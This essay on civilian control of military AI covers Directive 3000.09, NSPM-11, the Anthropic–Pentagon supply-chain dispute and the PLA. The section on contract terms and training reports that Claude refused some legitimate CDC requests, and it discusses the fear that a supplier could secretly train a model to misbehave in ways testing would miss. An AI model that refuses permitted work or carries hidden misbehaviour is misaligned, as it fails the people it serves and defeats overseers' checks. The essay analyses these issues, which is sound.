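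The American war in Vietnam is the best-known warning about such targets. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted figures that would show whether the United States was winning a war without a front line, and the count of enemy dead became the most prominent one. General William Westmoreland, the commander there, hoped to kill enemy troops faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them, which is much the same test that Zelensky set. McNamara had not asked anyone to lie, but his demand for numbers gave officers a reason to, because their superiors judged them partly by their body counts. Some units guessed at bodies they had not seen or counted dead civilians as enemy fighters. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977), and most of them said the counts were often inflated.

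Ukraine's two-video rule makes that kind of invention much harder, but it does less to resolve the ambiguities in an honest count. Ukraine's casualty figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, and some of the wounded may return to the front, as Emil Kastehelmi of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird pointed out to the Post. The ministry also helps set the values, confirms the strikes and publishes the results, so a minister whose success depends on the count oversees the people who produce it. No public evidence shows that Fedorov or anyone else pressed the reviewers to accept doubtful strikes. An outside audit of a random sample of videos would be a simple way to check.

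Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on 15 July 2026, after six months in which Ukraine's battlefield position had improved markedly. Dubenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky's Fedorov Ouster Raises Questions Amid 40-Day Campaign* that Fedorov had publicly confronted the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and that his dismissal set off protests across the country. Syrskyi later lost his post too. Military figures supported Fedorov, so the dispute was not simply between officers and a civilian. Nothing published links Fedorov's dismissal to the points system.

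Yevhen Khmara, who took over the ministry that announces the scheme's point values, previously commanded the Security Service's Alpha special operations centre (Orlova (2026), in *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine's Defense Ministry*), the unit that came first in the May rankings. That experience may help him see which targets the list neglects, but it is also a good reason for the ministry to publish how it chooses the values.

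## The Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons

Ukraine's defence ministry influences which targets drone crews choose by assigning a value to each. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers a different decision, whether to build and field weapons that choose targets themselves. It names the civilian officials and the military officer who must approve such a weapon, and lists what they have to check. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

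Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added nine pages, a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers, but no major new limits on what the armed services could develop. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

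### Which weapons need approval

The directive classifies a weapon by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile that an operator sends against it is semi-autonomous. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a missile sent to find any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

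The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Horowitz said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Other weapons must meet the directive's general standards but do not need the senior review. All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects. If a weapon was exempt because it defended a base, a commander must get approval before sending it out to seek targets.

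The directive is vague about who decides whether a weapon is exempt from senior review. The service developing a weapon submits it for review, officials must document any exemption, and a service can ask the working group for advice. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for more clarity on this point. The ambiguity matters for civilian control because a service that interprets an exemption broadly keeps the weapon from senior review, much as an officer who underestimates collateral damage keeps a strike from the defense secretary's review.

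### Two approvals and a waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment |
| Officer | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
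| Main evidence | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review | Test results, training, working controls, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use, completed legal review |

Each of the three can stop a weapon by withholding approval. All three verify the same list, whereas under Huntington's model the vice chairman would assess how well the weapon works and the under secretaries would decide what it is for. The process is closer to Cohen's dialogue, except that none of the three has the final word and the directive provides no way to settle a disagreement among them.

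In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense, a civilian who ranks above them, to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing standards or the service's required legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to inform Congress.

Outsiders cannot tell how often officials have approved or refused a weapon, or waived the senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review in the directive's first seven years. After the revision, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

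### One weapon through the review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for mobile rocket launchers and attacks them without human approval. The drone and all the numbers here are invented. The drone is autonomous because its operator chooses only the area and the type of target, not a specific group of targets. No exemption applies because the drone is lethal and is used to attack rather than defend.

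Before development, the reviewers look at the design and the test plan. They have to verify, for example, that the drone will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended, and that its targeting method accounts for the risk to everything else in the area.

Before fielding a weapon, officials look at its test results. On a test range with 200 launchers and 200 civilian trucks, the drone attacks 95 per cent of the launchers it meets and 2 per cent of the trucks, so about 2 per cent of its attacks are mistakes. The next table applies the same two rates in other places, assuming that the drone meets every vehicle once.

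| Place | Launchers | Trucks | Launchers attacked | Trucks attacked | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 200 | 200 | 190 | 4 | 2% |
| Farming district | 10 | 300 | 9.5 | 6 | 39% |
| Closed military zone | 10 | 15 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 3% |

The software performs equally well in all three places. In the farming district, trucks outnumber launchers so heavily that even a small error rate produces nearly as many mistakes as hits. A reviewer who accepts the test report's 2 per cent without asking about traffic has misinterpreted a correct figure. The directive calls for tests under "realistic conditions", which should prompt reviewers to ask about traffic, but they cannot learn from it what mix of vehicles to expect in the next war.

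Even with the right estimate, they need a goal to compare it with. By the earlier threshold formula, sending the drone to the farming district is worthwhile only if hitting a truck is less than about 1.6 times as bad as destroying a launcher is good. With the mix of vehicles on the test range, the limit would be about 47 times.

| Question for the reviewers | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| How often does the drone mistake a truck for a launcher, including when the enemy uses decoys? | Prediction |
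| How often does it stray outside its area or time limit? | Prediction |
| How quickly can engineers correct a fault after fielding? | Prediction |
| May it attack only launchers, or also the vehicles that supply them? | Goal |
| How many trucks may it hit for each launcher it destroys? | Goal, within the law |
| Where may commanders use it? | Goal, but the answer changes the share of mistakes |

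The directive gives no number for acceptable mistakes. Reviewers must verify that the designers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure, but the directive's glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Choosing such a threshold involves engineering, but it also requires deciding how bad an unintended attack would be, such as one that hits a truck.

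Much of the goal-setting happens outside the review. The glossary defines an unintended attack by what commanders and operators intended, together with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The reviewers therefore check mainly that the drone will do what its commander wants. They also set outer limits, because their approval covers particular missions, targets and surroundings. If the Army gets the drone approved for the closed zone and later wants to use it over farmland, it needs a new review if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval. This change clearly should count as substantial, because 39 per cent of attacks would go wrong over farmland, compared with 3 per cent in the closed zone.

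### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define that phrase. For the invented drone, an appropriate level could mean that an operator approves each attack, that an operator watches and can call off an attack, or that a commander draws the search area in the morning and does nothing more. In the last case, the commander makes one decision covering 310 vehicles in the farming district. That decision may be careful if the commander knows about the traffic, but nobody will look at an individual truck before the drone hits it.

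Officials often describe the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either.

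One reason to leave the phrase loose is that different weapons need different levels of human control. The operator of a ship's missile defense system has only seconds to react, so requiring approval for each shot could get the crew killed. A rule written for that system would be far too permissive for a drone that searches for vehicles to attack near a village. The drawback is that the three reviewers set the standard privately, case by case, so later reviewers could lower it without changing the directive.

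### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is one clause of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a wider document about AI in national security. As of 6 December, there appeared to be no public update to compare with the approvals of 2023, and no news report that Hegseth had issued one. He may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it.

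The memorandum offers little guidance on those approvals. The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing. An official could cite the memorandum to support either keeping or dropping the senior review.

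Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed update to the directive could weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also thought an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions but keeping its structure.

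The most detailed public proposal came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which in June approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", undefined | The same phrase, plus ways to supervise the system, interrupt it and take manual control |
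| Senior review | Department policy | Law |
| Records | Technology that relevant staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target |
| Failures | Monitoring by the service that owns the weapon | A central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific clause | Ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one |

Writing the review into law would matter most for civilian control, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress could remove a review required by law. The records would also help anyone investigating a bad strike determine whether it came from a wrong prediction or a permissive setting. NOTUS objects that the draft doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair, because a manual override lets a person intervene but doesn't ensure that anyone thinks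 about the target.

The provisions above come from the committee's June draft. The House passed its own bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House on 8 December. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of the June provisions.

### How a new command could shift authority

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", with a target date of 1 October 2027 for establishing it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. He cited Ukraine as showing the need for a system built to adapt. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*,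 report that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

The U.S. military services normally buy weapons and train people, and combatant commands such as Central Command fight with them. Special Operations Command does both, so Directive 3000.09 gives its commander the same duties as the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who have weapons designed and tested and submit them for senior review. If the Pentagon treats the new command the same way, a general or admiral will take over a step that a civilian secretary now controls for most weapons, including the early decision about whether a drone needs the review.

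Nothing announced so far would remove the two later approvals. But a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), suggests that the Pentagon may not wait for Congress to define the command's powers. It sets deadlines of 31 December for discussing those powers with Congress and 7 January for sending the president a nominee for commander. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, which does not list those authorities. Delegating approval of autonomous weapons to the new commander would preserve the principle of civilian control, because the secretary is a civilian, but the commander who wanted a weapon would then also approve it.

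Such a commander would have an interest in the answer even without that power, because the same headquarters would order the drone, train its crews, use it and report how it performed. Central Command was in a similar position when its analysts assessed an Iraqi army that it was training. The usual safeguard is an independent tester. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would check autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

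### Too slow or too narrow

Critics of the directive make two complaints, that it holds up useful weapons and that it ignores the software that now influences most strikes.

The complaint about delay has some support. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the original review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade", and CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous". The process may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, which would explain why few reviews are known. It is equally possible that few proposed weapons needed review. The Pentagon has published no figures on how long a review takes, so nobody outside the department can measure the delay.

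Some of the delay has other causes. Approvals for weapons that shoot down drones have historically been lengthy, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, and in November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed them up. Many of these weapons would already be exempt from the senior review because they defend bases and vehicles against objects in the air, so rewriting Directive 3000.09 would do little to speed up their approval.

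Frequent software updates are a better argument for change. Suppose engineers revise the invented drone's software every month, one revision in four is substantial enough to need two new approvals, and each approval takes a month. Three times a year, an improvement would reach the troops two months late, and the enemy might have changed its camouflage again by then. A faster check for revised versions of an approved weapon would address this delay while keeping the first review. Someone would still have to decide which changes are substantial, and the engineers best able to judge also want the update approved.

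The directive itself supports the other complaint. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and that exclusion appears to apply to targeting platforms such as Maven. Even if software connected to a missile were considered part of the weapon, the combination would count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review as long as a person selected each target. Software that helps produce 1,000 targets in a day can therefore enter service without the approvals needed for a single drone that selects a target, such as a rocket launcher, on its own.

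Suppose the invented drone now sends a picture and waits for an operator to click "yes" before it attacks. It is then semi-autonomous, so the Army no longer needs the three officials' approval. If the operator always clicks "yes", the drone still hits six trucks in the farming district. If the operator catches five of the six, mistakes fall from 39 per cent of attacks to about 10 per cent. The click therefore prevents mistakes only when the operator has the time and information to check the target.

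The senior review might have been useful for Maven. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the reviewers must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs" that could cause failures. For Maven, three senior officials would have been responsible for asking who updated the target database and what happened when a record was years old. But they might have accepted a bad answer, and the faulty record on the school in Minab was older than Maven's role in the war.

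The public evidence supports the complaint that the review is too narrow more than the complaint that it is too slow. Extending the full review to every program that sorts intelligence would be excessive, because many never affect a strike. Some lawmakers have started to address the narrow scope. Gallego asked Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent attacks on American troops that result from decision-support systems' recommendations. The Senate committee's bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. That would extend the directive's central phrase to planning software, where it would be as undefined as it is for weapons.

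## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Directive 3000.09 leaves the limits on autonomous weapons to Pentagon officials. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, insisted on two limits of its own, and the Pentagon rejected them. Echevarria had expected technology firms to become a third party in the dialogue between politicians and officers, but he was thinking of firms that would sell advice without attaching conditions to it.

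### What each side wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

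That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this a general rule, directing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The instruction was in a section of his AI strategy subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under such a clause, the law and the government's own orders still limit what officers do with a model, but the supplier adds no limits of its own.

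Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

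The argument about weapons is largely a prediction. Anthropic was well placed to make it because it had tested the model, and the Pentagon could have checked it with its own trials. The argument would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. The argument about surveillance is mostly a judgment about how much a government should know about its citizens, and a company has no special authority to make that judgment. Anthropic's claim that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose is also a judgment.

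Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, saw a contradiction because the first threat implied that the company was dangerous and the second that it was essential. A government could reasonably believe both, since a buyer has the most reason to worry about a supplier's conditions when it cannot do without the product.

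Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Both allowed up to six months for the change, and Central Command used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael, who had just written the assessment behind the designation, emailed Amodei on 4 March about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

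### Contract terms, training and technical access

A company can try to limit how customers use its model by setting terms in the contract, training the model a certain way, or keeping technical control of it.

Anthropic's two limits on Claude Gov were only contract terms. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon and used it in an attack, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports. It could then have sued, ended the agreement or withheld the next model, but none of these steps would have stopped the attack. Contract terms like these mainly restrain officials who intend to comply and lawyers who review projects before they start.

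Training can make a model refuse a request even when nobody at the company is monitoring it. But the model receives only the request, which may not show who or what sent it. An analyst and a drone's software operating with no person involved can send identical prompts to find the trucks in a photograph. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

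Technical access is the most powerful way to enforce limits on use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for prohibited uses and cut off a customer during one. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes block it. On Claude Gov, the equivalent safeguard only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. To update it, the company had to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested before use.

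Michael's assessment nevertheless warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. By the summer the government's lawyers had dropped that claim, telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly train a future version to misbehave. Testing cannot fully rule this out. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A test of 10,000 prompts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. But testing has the same limits for every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

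That left the question of whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic's managers. Michael complained of their hostility in the press and said that an executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael's best point was that, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack should not have to call a supplier for permission.

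### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement provision, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
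| Does the risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open disagreement about a contract. The government replied that Amodei had argued for AI safety for years without consequences, and that officials acted only once he refused their terms. The timing supports this argument, but Michael's memo listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons its "risk level" had risen.

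How officials produced the assessment matters as much for civilian control. An assessment of supply-chain risk is a prediction about what a supplier will do, and Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to make it before the secretary decides. Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday, and Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page assessment by the following Monday. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no documented concern about such a risk before that week. This is stronger evidence of politicisation from above than anything published about General Kruse's dismissal, because the record shows that the conclusion came before the analysis. Hegseth may still have sincerely believed that Anthropic posed a risk.

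In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, and said that judges should hesitate to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and so considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". On that reading, the contract limits were themselves the risk, so the Pentagon did not have to predict sabotage.

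Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She thought Congress had written the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern. The objection is strong because officials can read an open contract term and refuse to sign, but they cannot refuse a hidden flaw that they don't know about.

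The rulings conflict more in principle than in practice. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. Judge Lin ruled against the ban across other agencies, and the government admitted to her that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She also said the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier.

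On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. He based his prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

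### What the June memorandum requires of suppliers

While the lawsuits continued, Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for every supplier. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum and also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

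This clearly rules out a remote off switch, but its effect on training is less clear. A model that refuses some requests does prevent some uses, but the government can test for refusals and decide whether to accept them before it fields the model. Contract terms are even harder to classify. A promise not to use Claude for surveillance gives Anthropic a legal claim rather than a technical capability, yet an official could argue that the right to end a contract is a capability to prevent use. The memorandum does not repeat Hegseth's phrase "any lawful use". Agencies will have to settle these questions when they write contracts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

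Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the clause does not require them to tell Congress.

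The memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". It does not specify who sets the objectives. The supplier steers a model by training it, an agency can steer it again by customising it, and an officer may steer it a little by typing instructions. The definition, read together with the ban on supplier control, seems meant to put the government in charge. But the government includes the president, the defense secretary, generals and the programmers on their staffs, and civilian control depends on which of them chooses the objectives.

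Responsibility falls on "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies", who must ensure that their people use AI without violating civil liberties, censoring speech or embedding ideological bias. This has the advantage that a commander cannot blame the supplier or the machine, which guards against what Erskine calls misplaced responsibility. But a brigade commander does not choose the model, see its training data or write the Pentagon's contract. To meet the obligation, the commander would need test results and permission to stop using a model that failed. The memorandum orders standard testing methods but gives commanders no explicit right to reject a system.

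### Who decides what counts as bias

The memorandum bans the national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". It defines 11 terms, but "ideological bias" is not one of them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* links the ban to a July 2025 order that keeps the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", but that wording does not narrow the term's meaning much.

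People can test for bias in a prediction by checking the model's calibration. For example, analysts can measure whether a model is overconfident about buildings in one ethnic group's neighbourhoods but not another's. Competent testers with reliable information about what the buildings were should reach much the same answer, whatever the model's makers believe about politics.

Goals cannot be tested that way. Suppose two companies' models make no factual errors but weigh mistaken strikes differently, so the more cautious model recommends 400 strikes on the 1,000 invented buildings and the other recommends 700. An official who wants more strikes could call the cautious model ideologically biased, and a human rights lawyer could say the same of the other one.

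The sensible standard is the ratio of harm to benefit that elected leaders have approved, within the law. If they have approved the less cautious ratio, the cautious model departs from their instructions, and adjusting it to match is legitimate. If they have never set a ratio, an official who calls the cautious model biased and has engineers adjust it is personally setting the goal while appearing to correct an error. A company does the same if it trains its own ratio into a model without telling the buyer.

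In practice, agency heads define bias, because they decide whether a company's conduct is inconsistent with the memorandum and so whether to end its contracts. For military systems, the defense secretary makes that decision. A company could challenge a termination in court, but the September ruling suggests that judges in Washington would defer considerably to the secretary. The Pentagon could reduce the danger of abuse by publishing a definition of bias and requiring anyone who alleges it to state whether the fault is in a model's predictions or in the values it applies.

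### Presidents, companies and Congress

Hegseth's argument for letting elected leaders decide is stronger than his rhetoric. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and "a right to be wrong" means little if a supplier can take it back through its terms of service. The Fact Sheet says that eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. If each had attached two limits of its own, officers would have had to follow 16 rules that no legislature had passed, with terms such as "lethal autonomous warfare" that the companies might define differently. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful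 military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

This argument is persuasive for systems already in the field, but less so as a defence of the designation, because Anthropic had no technical control over the deployed model and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The case for Anthropic begins with a company's freedom to refuse work. An arms maker may decline to build a particular missile. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot refuse one use as easily, because the same software drafts letters and helps choose targets, so it has to sell with conditions or not sell at all. Its engineers also know how the model fails, and if saying so gets a company excluded, other suppliers may keep quiet. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for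 refusing Pentagon demands.

A company's freedom to refuse is easiest to defend when the buyer has alternatives, and Hegseth said he had many. If every leading company insisted on the same limits, a handful of executives would in effect be making defence policy. A company also has commercial reasons to want a reputation for principle, so its account of its own motives deserves some scepticism.

Congress could settle much of this by putting limits into law. A statute would bind every supplier and later presidents. It would also fit the Pentagon's contract language, because "any lawful use" would exclude whatever Congress had prohibited. Legislation is the best answer on surveillance in particular, because Amodei's complaint was that the law had fallen behind the technology, and the memorandum forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which leaves any such gap open. The Senate committee's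 June provisions on autonomous weapons and attack planning would at least partly address the other limit.

But a law needs legislators who enforce it. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Judge Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more. A statute on surveillance or weapons would need records that inspectors could examine, and a committee willing to demand them from secret programmes. Legislation is also slow, and a definition of autonomy written for one generation of models may fit the next badly.

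The three positions conflict less than they appeared to in the public dispute. A company can be free to refuse a sale without controlling what it has already sold, and the president can direct the use of a fielded system within limits set by Congress. The hard case is a supplier that attaches conditions to a sale. The Pentagon has good reason to reject conditions it cannot work with, but it could have protected its authority by buying elsewhere, without finding that Anthropic was a security risk.

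### The missing military view

The officials whom the California order describes as making or recommending the designation held civilian posts. They were Hegseth and Michael, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment and the Pentagon's chief information officer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, retired senior officers joined former service secretaries in a brief supporting Anthropic. But the officers spoke as private citizens and could not report what commanders currently needed.

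Serving officers had good reason to stay out of a public argument between a president and a company. Huntington would have approved of their silence, and Brooks might have worried if they had spoken out. Those reasons did not apply to private advice. Anthropic told the court that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and no one contradicted this. That feedback doesn't show whether Claude could safely choose targets by itself, but the officers who used it every day would have known more about its mistakes than Hegseth did.

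No published record shows that Hegseth or Michael asked military commanders for advice, though Hegseth did poll his top commanders before cutting the civilian protection programme. They could have told him whether the ban on lethal autonomous warfare had ever blocked a mission, how long it would take to replace Claude, and whether their own trials supported Amodei's claim that it was not reliable enough. The memorandum provides one opportunity for such advice, since the defense secretary must develop the new testing methods through the director of the National Security Agency, who is normally a general or admiral. The White House's science adviser and the national cyber director will then review those methods before publication.

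## The Chinese Communist Party, its army and AI advice to commanders

Hegseth argued against Anthropic's limits on the grounds that American voters can remove a president. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, cannot be voted out. By January 2026, purges had brought down five of the six officers who had led the PLA with him since 2022. The PLA was meanwhile asking companies for software to advise its commanders, and some American researchers think its leaders want that software to make up for officers they do not trust. The purges and the software requests are well documented, but there is much less evidence that distrust of officers explains the requests.

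### Party control inside the army

The party runs the army through the Central Military Commission. According to the political scientist Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the commission has had seven seats since 2017: a chairman, two vice-chairmen and four other members. Xi Jinping, the chairman, claims the right to make every military decision himself under what the party calls the chairman responsibility system.

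In practice he left the army some freedom. Saunders writes in *PLA Watch #17* that many scholars assume a tacit bargain, in which the party gives the army some autonomy on military matters and the army stays politically loyal to the party. This resembles Huntington's model, except that Chinese officers owe loyalty to one party instead of staying neutral between several.

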